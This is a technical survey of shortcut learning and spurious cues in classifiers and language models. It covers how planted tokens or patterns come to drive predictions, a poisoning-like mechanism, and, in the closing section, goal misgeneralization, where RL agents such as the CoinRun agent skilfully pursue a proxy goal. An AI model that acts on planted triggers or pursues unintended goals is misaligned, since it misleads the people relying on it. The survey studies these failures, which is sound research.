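Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that reduces its errors fastest. Relying on a cue that is easy to detect and nearly always appears with one label reduces errors quickly.

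A classifier with two features is enough to show the effect. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The cue $c$ equals $y$ in every training example, and a genuine feature $g$ equals $y$ in 80% of them. The classifier computes a score $s = w_c c + w_g g$ and gives the label $+1$ a probability of $\sigma(s)$. One training step changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta \cdot \text{mean}\big[\, y\, x_j\, \sigma(-ys) \,\big]$$

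where $x_j$ is the feature and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The last factor is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, so examples that it already classifies confidently and correctly contribute little.

If both weights start at zero, that factor is 0.5 for every example. The first step adds $0.5\eta$ to the cue's weight but only $0.3\eta$ to the genuine feature's. As the cue's weight grows, the classifier becomes confident on the whole training set, which leaves few errors for the genuine feature to correct. The genuine feature's weight levels off at about 0.7, half of the 1.4 it would reach without the cue, while the cue's weight keeps growing.

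Suppose training stops when $w_c = 3$. If a new example has a cue that points to $+1$ and a genuine feature that points to $-1$, the score is 2.3 and the classifier is 91% confident in $+1$. If the cue is missing, so that $c = 0$, the classifier uses only the genuine feature and is still right 80% of the time. A test on clean data would therefore not reveal the problem, which appears only when the cue and the genuine feature disagree.

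A language model also has to work out its features from the text, which gives simple cues a further advantage. The Brown thesis assumes that a planted token shifts the model's internal representation of a text by roughly the same vector $\psi$ each time:

$$\phi(x_{\text{planted}}) = \phi(x) + \alpha\psi$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the representation of the original text and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shift. Training on marked examples then pushes the weights in nearly the same direction every time, and even a rank-1 addition can capture a single direction. Judging whether a critic liked a film takes many directions, because critics express approval in many ways.

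This is a good explanation of why a low rank doesn't prevent a model from learning the cue. The thesis also uses it to explain why a higher rank should increase reliance on a single token, but this is less convincing because it assumes that the token alone can bring the training error close to its minimum. When half of one class contains the token, three quarters of all the reviews don't, and the token doesn't determine which class those belong to. The thesis doesn't present the argument as a formal proof.

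A dataset can contain words that predict the label without affecting it, even if nobody planted them. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) gives the example of "Nolan" in film reviews, in contrast to "good" and "boring", which bear on whether a review is positive. Rare words are especially likely to predict the label by chance. If the labels are evenly split, a word that appears in ten reviews and is unrelated to the label has a 0.2% chance of appearing in only one class. Among 5,000 such words, about ten would predict the label perfectly. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) derives a general formula for the expected number of these chance predictors and reports that most of them influence trained models.

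Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents these words. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) traces the problem to the representations of spurious words moving close to those of genuine ones, as if "Nolan" had become a synonym for "good". Limiting how far fine-tuning could move the representations made the models more robust.

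A handful of training examples can be enough to make an image classifier respond to a planted pattern. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few images from one class, in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and measured the share for which the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. With a strong noise pattern, this share increased significantly after only one to three training images were marked. A rise of 0.1 often won't change the predicted class, so this effect is much weaker than the one that dates had on film reviews. The planted-word experiments don't provide a comparable minimum, because they always planted the word in at least a quarter of a class's examples.

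As in the two-feature classifier, accuracy on clean test images barely changed, while accuracy on images with the pattern fell significantly. The networks generally learned noise spread across the whole image more easily than a small patch in one corner. A person checking the training data would be more likely to notice the patch than the noise.

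## Whether sparse cues predict failure when the data change

A spurious cue causes errors when the data change and the cue no longer goes with the right label. Carter and colleagues wrote that the sparse patterns behind their networks' decisions "portend potential model fragility", which is a reasonable guess but needs its own evidence. Subset size, or any other measure of reliance on cues, is useful as a warning only if it predicts failures that the ordinary test score doesn't.

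### A small model of the question

Suppose a classifier recognizes an object from features that are each present or absent. In the training data, every feature appears whenever the object does. After the data change, each feature appears with the object with probability 0.7, independently of the others. When there is no object, each feature appears with probability 0.05. The classifier can miss an object or raise a false alarm.

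A rule that responds to any one of $m$ features misses the object with probability $0.3^m$ and raises a false alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^m$. For a rule that requires all $m$ features, these probabilities are $1 - 0.7^m$ and $0.05^m$.

| Rule | Features in a sufficient subset | Disjoint subsets | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular feature | 1 | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 | 2.7% | 14% |
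| All of five | 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.00003% |
| All of three | 3 | 1 | 66% | 0.01% |
| Any three of five | 3 | 1 | 16% | 0.1% |

The rule that needs five features misses the object most often, although the size of its sufficient subset would suggest that it is the safest. It almost never raises a false alarm, so whether it is a good rule depends on which error matters more. The first two rules have sufficient subsets of the same size, but one has no spare cue and therefore misses eleven times as many objects as the other.

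SIScollection would reveal that difference because it counts disjoint subsets, but it can't distinguish the last two rules. For each, it finds one subset of three features and stops because too few features remain to form another. The last rule does much better because it has ten overlapping sufficient subsets.

The 2.7% miss rate also depends on the cues disappearing independently. If the three interchangeable cues are a ruler, a pen mark and the lighting of one clinic, they may all disappear together when the classifier moves to another clinic, in which case the miss rate is 30%.

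A cue's relationship to the label can also reverse instead of disappearing. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a classifier that could use an object's shape or its colour. Colour agreed with the label with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ in the shifted test. At $p = 0.98$, the classifier's accuracy approached 99% in training but was only 14% on the shifted test. A rule based on shape alone stayed near 85% on both, so choosing between the two by accuracy on the original data would have favoured the classifier that failed after the shift.

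### Smaller subsets behind wrong answers

The main evidence that subset size matters comes from comparing images classified by the same network. Carter and colleagues compared the SIS sizes of images a network classified correctly with those of images it got wrong. The correctly classified images had larger subsets on average at every confidence threshold, for all three network designs. The same was true on a random sample of 2,000 images from CIFAR-10-C, the damaged version of the test set.

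Lower confidence is unlikely to explain why the misclassified images had smaller subsets. The networks were less confident on these images, but that should have made the subsets larger. With a threshold of 0.9, an image that starts at 0.99 can lose 0.09 before it falls below the threshold, while one that starts at 0.91 can lose only 0.01, so the search should have to keep more pixels of the second image.

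The argument isn't conclusive, because confidence often rises as backward selection removes pixels, so the starting confidence doesn't determine where the search ends. The mix of classes is a more serious concern. Average SIS size differs significantly between predicted classes, and the comparison pools all ten. If most confident mistakes fall in classes that need few pixels, the gap would appear even if size were unrelated to correctness within each class. Comparing images with the same predicted class would test this.

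Even if the link is real, it concerns differences between images, not between networks. Carter and colleagues draw no conclusions from comparing networks because the networks are uncalibrated, and their own figures support that caution. The table shows the average SIS sizes from the supplement alongside percentage accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

| Network | SIS, share of image | SIS after calibration | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Points lost |
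|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 92.5 | 69.4 | 23.1 |
| ResNet18 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 95.2 | 75.1 | 20.1 |
| VGG16 | 2.2% | 8.3% | 93.7 | 74.1 | 19.6 |

Before calibration, the network with the smallest subsets lost the least accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect if sparse cues predicted failure. After calibration, the three networks fall in the expected order, with larger subsets going with smaller losses. But the calibrated VGG16 figure comes from only 23 images, and three networks would fall in this order by chance one time in six. Temperature scaling also leaves every predicted class unchanged, so it can't affect a network's accuracy on corrupted images. Because it still changes subset sizes this much, they are hard to use for comparing networks.

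### Why networks trained on few pixels did no worse

The networks that Carter and colleagues trained on 5% of the pixels classified corrupted images about as accurately as ordinary networks did using whole images. ResNet20 scored 70.6%, against 69.4% for its ordinary counterpart, ResNet18 75.3% against 75.1%, and VGG16 73.3% against 74.1%. This suggests that relying on a few pixels did not make the networks more fragile.

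This is much less reassuring than it looks, because the search chose the pixels using the whole corrupted image. It could avoid corrupted areas, and its choice of pixels may have revealed the original network's prediction, a form of label leakage. The original networks scored 70.7%, 75.2% and 74.0% on the same subsets, within a percentage point of the new networks' scores. So the test mostly measured how well the original networks handled corruption. A better test would choose the pixels from the clean version of each image before corrupting it.

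Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels avoid this problem because the pixels were chosen without regard to the image's content. ResNet20's accuracy on random pixels fell from 50.3% on clean images to 44.0% on corrupted ones. After subtracting the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, the three random-pixel networks kept about 85% of their accuracy, while the whole-image networks kept 72% to 77%. Having few pixels therefore did not by itself make a network more sensitive to these corruptions. Scattered pixels probably reveal only coarse properties, such as overall colour, and many of those survive blur and noise. The extra accuracy of whole-image networks may depend on finer detail that corruption destroys.

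### Blanking pixels and combining networks

Interventions give stronger evidence than correlations. If a change to training makes a network rely less on sparse cues, and the network then does better on shifted data, the two are more likely to be connected.

Carter and colleagues tried input dropout, which blanks a random fifth of the pixels in every training and test image, and ensembling, which averages the scores of several networks. Both enlarged the SIS. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after each change. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 new photographs that other researchers collected in a similar way to CIFAR-10, from the same repository.

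| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, dropout | 92.5 → 91.0 | 69.4 → 75.5 | 84.0 → 81.9 |
| ResNet18, dropout | 95.2 → 94.2 | 75.1 → 80.4 | 88.9 → 86.3 |
| VGG16, dropout | 93.7 → 91.1 | 74.1 → 80.4 | 86.2 → 81.0 |
| ResNet18, ensemble | 95.2 → 96.1 | 75.1 → 77.0 | 88.9 → 90.3 |

Dropout raised accuracy on corrupted images by 5 to 6 points but lowered it on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 by 2 to 5 points, a larger drop than on the original test set. This fits poorly with the researchers' idea that dropout disrupts spurious signals. A network that relied less on quirks of CIFAR-10 and more on the objects themselves should, if anything, have done better on new photographs. The comparison isn't decisive, because CIFAR-10.1 comes from the same source as CIFAR-10 and may share its quirks. Still, a simpler explanation is that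 blanked pixels resemble some of the corruptions, so dropout trained the networks on similarly damaged images.

In the small model, when dropout removes a fifth of the pixels, a rule that needs five particular pixels has all of them only 33% of the time, while a rule that accepts any one of three has at least one 99% of the time. This suggests that training with dropout should favour redundant evidence. Since the subsets also grew, the networks may have moved towards something like "any three of five" on a much larger scale, where many pixels contribute and no single one is necessary. That would change how the networks use the input, but the contributing pixels could still be meaningless to a person.

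Ensembling is easier to interpret. Averaging dilutes a cue that affects only one network, so a subset must be effective across several networks to produce a confident answer. Each network still relies on its own cues as much as before, but the ensemble gained about 2 points on corrupted images and 1.4 on new photographs. Subsets may also have grown partly because averaging makes the output less confident, just as temperature scaling enlarges subsets without changing any answer.

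### Training a network towards the object

*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* targets the cue more directly. A relevance map scores each region of a photograph from 0 to 1 by how much it contributes to the predicted class. The researchers compute the map from the transformer's attention values and gradients, then fine-tune the transformer until the map fits the object. Let $R$ be the map and $S$ a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Fine-tuning minimizes

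$$0.8\,\big[\,2\,\text{MSE}(R \odot (1-S),\, 0) + 0.3\,\text{MSE}(R \odot S,\, 1)\,\big] + 0.2\,L_{\text{class}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first term penalizes relevance in the background, and the second rewards relevance across the whole object. $L_{\text{class}}$ rewards confidence in the class the transformer already predicts, to stop accuracy from collapsing. The procedure needs only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 classes.

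The researchers tested the result on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and on synthetic images of rotated objects. The table shows accuracy in percent for ViT-B, a standard transformer, including versions trained without one of the terms.

| Version | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5 | 35.1 | 39.1 |
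| Fine-tuned with all terms | 80.3 | 42.2 | 46.2 |
| Without the background term | 81.5 | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Without the object term | 80.2 | 41.8 | 45.6 |

Seven transformers gained an average of 5 points on ObjectNet and lost an average of 0.8 on ImageNet. Classes that weren't in the fine-tuning data gained about as much as those that were, which suggests that the transformers learned something general from those few photographs.

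It is less clear that they learned to ignore backgrounds. ViT-B still gained 4.6 points on ObjectNet without the background term, compared with 7.1 with it. It also gained 7 points on rotated objects, where the difficulty lies mainly in the object's position. The background term mattered more for DeiT-B, another transformer, whose gain on ObjectNet fell from 4.5 points to 1.6 without it.

The relevance maps moved towards the objects. On ViT-B, the share of pixels that the map correctly assigned to object or background rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. But fine-tuning rewarded this shift, so it isn't independent evidence that the transformer's answers depend less on the background. A better check would be to test the model before and after fine-tuning on the same photographs with their backgrounds swapped.

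### Robust networks that still rely on cues

Robustness and reliance can even move in opposite directions. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs and added noise either to the object or to the background. If $a_{fg}$ is a network's accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ the average of the two, its relative foreground sensitivity is

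$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, so the score runs from −1 to 1 and a network doesn't score higher simply for coping well with noise. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores $0.2/0.6 = 0.33$. The score is positive because noise on the object hurts accuracy more, as one would want.

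Adversarial training, which makes networks resist tiny deliberate changes to an image, lowered this score for ResNets, meaning they became more sensitive to the background relative to the object. All the networks in the study were at least 90% accurate on its ten classes, so the difference barely showed in ordinary test accuracy.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested whether classifiers rely on spurious cues by using real photographs that show a cue without the object. They split each class score of an adversarially trained ResNet50 into components that reflect different groups of training images, and people inspected the ten most promising components for every ImageNet class. The first pass took about 13 hours, and the inspection yielded 322 spurious cues in 233 classes. One cue for hummingbirds is a bird feeder, which is clearly visible in about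 15% of the hummingbird training images. Four networks classified photographs of feeders without a hummingbird as hummingbirds, including some with bees on the feeder, although ImageNet has a separate class for bees.

In the small model's terms, these are false alarms. The ordinary test set reveals few of them because it contains few feeders without birds. Photographs of empty feeders, unlike masked images, could easily come up in use.

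For 100 of the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs each and measured how well a network separates them from real members of the class. The score is an AUC, here the chance that the network gives the class a higher probability on a real member than on a photograph with only the cue. They also tested a repair called SpuFix, which subtracts any positive contribution of the identified components from the class score:

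$$f_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

Here $f_k$ is the score for class $k$ before conversion to a probability, $\alpha_l$ is the contribution of component $l$, and $\mathcal{S}_k$ contains the spurious components.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | AUC | AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
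| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, more pre-training data | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B, more pre-training data | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G, more pre-training data | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

More accurate networks generally relied less on the cues, but not always. ConvNeXt-L was almost 4 points more accurate than ViT-B but separated the photographs less well. Extra pre-training data helped, partly because the larger dataset has separate classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders. SpuFix changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 points for every network except the ResNet50, so two versions of a network can have nearly the same test accuracy but respond differently to a bird feeder with no birds.

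The dataset doesn't measure how often such failures would occur in use, because the researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks misclassified it. One of the four was the ResNet50 that they used to find the cues, which biases that network's score downward. But another adversarially trained ResNet50, from a different group, scored almost as low, at 0.651.

### Equal test scores, unequal failures

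D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks trained in the same way often fail differently when the data change. A common explanation for such failures is that the training data reward the wrong rule, but then the networks should fail in the same way. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, may then decide which of these models a developer gets.

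They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The corruptions are at their most severe level.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
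| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, two ResNet-50s with nearly identical ImageNet scores could easily differ by 5 points. Within each group, neither the ImageNet score nor the score on one corruption strongly predicted the score on another corruption. Accuracy varied much less within each group on ObjectNet. Even so, two ResNet-50s gave different answers on about half of the ObjectNet images, on average, and two BiT copies on about a quarter.

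The same thing happened with models for medical images. Ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease varied significantly more in AUC on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained five copies of BERT and fine-tuned each 20 times. On a sentence-similarity task, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The models' reliance on such gender associations varied substantially with the random seed. So even when the data contain a shortcut, not every model trained on them necessarily learns it.

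This fits the finding that pixels sufficient for one ResNet18 mostly failed on another. It also means a measurement of cue reliance applies to one set of trained weights, not to the whole design. Models that differ only in the seed would be ideal for testing whether subset size predicts failure when the data change, because their benchmark scores are nearly equal and can't explain why some fail more than others. One could calibrate the 50 ResNet-50s, measure the size and number of their sufficient subsets, and check whether either predicts their accuracy on pixelated images. No one seems to have published such a test.

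### When the ordinary test score is a good forecast

A forecast based on cues also has to compete with the ordinary test score, which often works remarkably well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on its original test set against its accuracy on shifted data. They converted accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 98% to 99% then counts about eleven times as much as one from 50% to 51%. On this scale, the models fell close to a straight line:

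$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy})$$

Across 1,060 models, a line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set, explained 99.7% of the variation. The corresponding figures were 99.6% for ImageNet and its re-collected test set, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Models were usually less accurate on the shifted data, but their ranking hardly changed.

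The CIFAR-10 models included nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines as well as deep networks. These methods presumably rely on different features, yet they fell on the same line. For shifts like these, knowing which cues a model uses would add very little to a prediction based on its score.

This is consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' findings, because a line can fit models with accuracies from 30% to 95% almost perfectly without predicting which of two 76% models will do better. Miller and colleagues also found shifts where the line no longer fits, including Gaussian noise and Camelyon17. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue slides, and the shifted test uses slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The hospitals stain and scan their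 slides differently, so a model's reliance on colour might well affect its accuracy there.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging often produces the straight line. Suppose a cue still works on 900 of 1,000 shifted images but misleads on the other 100. A model that relies more on the cue might gain 5 percentage points of accuracy on the 900 images and lose 20 on the rest. It would get 45 more images right and 20 more wrong, so its overall accuracy would rise by 2.5 points, hiding the failure on the 100 images.

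Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted data for groups of examples on which the line breaks down. Such a search may find a group by chance, or gather images that are simply hard. Chance is less likely here because the groups are semantically coherent. According to MIT LIDS's *why its critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, the researchers also separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing difficulty with a spurious cue.

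*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many of the benchmarks themselves don't contain a harmful change in the cue. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognize cows by green pasture and camels by desert sand. If the shifted photographs come from another country but still show cows on grass, the cue still works and a model that relies on it will look robust. So the straight line is good evidence that relying on the cue did little harm on those benchmarks, but weak evidence that it would do little harm elsewhere.

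### Shortcut measures as forecasts for language models

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of ranking popular question-answering models, all trained on SQuAD. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups.

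They compared rankings with Kendall's τ (unrelated to the confidence threshold), which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half. The first column of numbers gives τ between each dataset's ranking and the average ranking by shortcut reliance. The last column gives the average drop for a model trained on that dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with shortcut ranking | Drop after training on it |
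|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (the original data) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

A value of 0.81 means that the rankings agree on about 90% of pairs, and 0.09 means about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Shortcut reliance therefore predicts the order of models on some new datasets but not on others. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relies on shortcuts 23% more than the model that relies on them least.

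Part of the reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on the other datasets used the same shortcuts, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. When the same shortcut works on a new dataset, a model that uses it may even score higher.

The more modest agreements are also hard to interpret, because the agreement for ordinary SQuAD accuracy already reaches 0.70. A weaker model will tend to do worse both on new datasets and on questions that shortcuts can't solve, because those questions may just be harder. To show that the shortcut measure adds something, one would have to compare models with equal SQuAD accuracy. The study also covers only models that pick an answer out of a passage, a much narrower task than current language models perform.

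Partial-input tests have given a useful warning of failure on shifted data in at least one case. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images and are used to help train other models. Some had learned text-only shortcuts that worked well on data like their training data but failed on other data. A training method designed to counter these shortcuts raised average accuracy across six settings with shifted data from 68.1% to 78.5%. This is better evidence than a correlation between rankings, because the researchers changed how much the models relied on the shortcuts, and accuracy on shifted data improved.

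Training against known cues can have drawbacks, however. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on varying proportions of examples with misleading cues. As the proportion rose, both models improved on kinds of cue absent from the fine-tuning data but got worse on ordinary examples. The paper suggests that the models may have learned a new shortcut. For example, they might have learned to reject the answer that fits the setting, which works only when the setting is misleading.

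Confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs fail when a strong shortcut is present, because the model stays highly confident in its wrong answer. Stability under small changes can also mislead, because a stable prediction may be one that rests on the spurious cue. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied a fixed perturbation to the training images of a fully trained classifier and found that predictions flipped far more often on images that break the spurious rule. Kumar suggests that the classifier handles most images with one shared rule and fits the exceptions individually, which makes those fits fragile.

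Kumar used this to find the exceptions without any labels for the cue, then gave them more weight in training. On Waterbirds, a benchmark that places land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels gave 85.8%.

When labels for the cue exist, measuring accuracy separately for each group seems the most direct way to predict failure, but it needs enough examples of the rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that average group accuracy on validation data consistently overestimated accuracy on test data, and sometimes favoured the wrong settings. Some groups in the study were tiny. If a group has two validation images and a model has a 50% chance of classifying each correctly, it gets both right a quarter of the time. Among ten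 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score on that group is 94%.

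## Whether sparse cues explain agents that pursue the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on a spurious cue gives wrong answers when the cue stops working. An agent, which takes a series of actions in an environment, may instead keep its skills and use them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. It looks like shortcut learning on a larger scale, except that the agent's goal, unlike a set of scattered pixels, is usually easy for a person to name.

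### Wrong goals, lost skills and bad rewards

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts an agent's policy $\pi$, the probability of each action in each situation, to earn more of a reward $R$. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns little of $R$ in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, $R'$.

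To make "appears to" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $h$. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other that it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule from observations to actions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(h) = \sum_{R} p(h \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(h) = \sum_{d} p(h \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. The behavior counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average. In a simple grid world, paths to the goal's former location were roughly 8 million times as probable under the goal-directed explanation as under the device explanation. Random paths fit the device explanation better. The calculation is impractical in complex environments, so in video games the researchers judged the goal from the agent's behavior.

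Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and require that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. One of their agents had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and scored far worse than a random policy, even though the agent's observations included its penalties.

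Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent scores poorly on a correct reward, differs from reward misspecification, in which the agent scores well on a reward that doesn't capture what the designers wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can happen at once. How to fix an agent depends on whether it has the wrong goal or lacks competence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says that a better internal model of the environment would help an incompetent agent, but could make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

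### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

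In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with a moved coin. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. They suggest that the small difference arises because the agent is better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

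It is unclear whether the coin influenced the agents at all. Shah and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, but Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would.

The agent could also have been running to the end of the level to reach the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes its behavior better than "reach the wall". But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned a different proxy. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to those values.

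The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. This is surprisingly little, because an agent that misses 41% of moved coins, like the one Armstrong and colleagues trained, would miss the reward for that reason in only about 0.8% of all training levels. Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement by placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level.

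However, 2% isn't enough in every environment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal. With standard training, agents in two of their three grid worlds pursued the proxy until this share reached about 10%, while in the third, 1% was enough.

They also proved that a small share of distinguishing levels can fail to prevent misgeneralization. Let $\alpha$ be that share, scale the total reward in a level to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere falls short of that average by at most $\alpha$, so if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training may settle on it. To fix this, they trained on levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the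 best possible one. This prevented misgeneralization in many cases where standard training didn't, but one version did worse than standard training in the most complex world, where the best possible score was hard to estimate.

### From a sufficient proxy to a wrong goal

The argument that links sparse cues to wrong goals has four premises:

1. In training, a proxy is enough to choose the rewarded actions.
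2. The policy comes to depend on the proxy.
3. In deployment, the proxy and the intended goal come apart.
4. The agent remains capable when they do.

If all four premises hold, the agent may competently pursue the proxy, but it doesn't have to, because its policy can depend on both the proxy and the goal. The second premise therefore needs to mean that the policy follows the proxy when the two conflict.

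A search for minimal subsets could provide evidence for the first premise. Let $a$ be the action that the agent takes on a training frame $x$. If a subset $S$ that excludes the coin satisfies $\pi(a \mid x_S) \geq \tau$, the trained network can select the rewarded action without the coin in its input. A partial-input test would be more direct. It would train a new agent with the coin painted out of every frame and check whether that agent does as well as the original.

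The search is weaker evidence for the second premise, because showing that a cue is sufficient doesn't show that the agent relies on it. A training frame can't settle the third premise, which is about the deployment environment, or the fourth, which is about whole episodes.

### A minimal subset for one CoinRun frame

A single frame can reveal little about which goal an agent is pursuing, as two hypothetical CoinRun policies show. The coin-seeker moves towards the coin if it is in view and otherwise moves right, while the right-runner always moves right. Even an ideal coin-seeker has to move right by default, because CoinRun scrolls sideways and the coin is out of view for much of a level. In those frames, the two policies act the same.

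| Position of the coin | Coin-seeker's action | Its minimal subset | Right-runner's action | Its minimal subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of view | Right | None | Right | None |
| To the right | Right | None | Right | None |
| To the left | Left | The coin | Right | None |

On a training frame, both policies would choose "right" with every pixel masked, so the search would return no subset for either. The policies differ only when the coin is behind the character, which never happens in training. On such a frame, the direction the agent moves would be enough to tell them apart. Beyond that, the search would only identify the pixels that make a coin-seeker turn around, which might be the whole coin or a few dots of its color.

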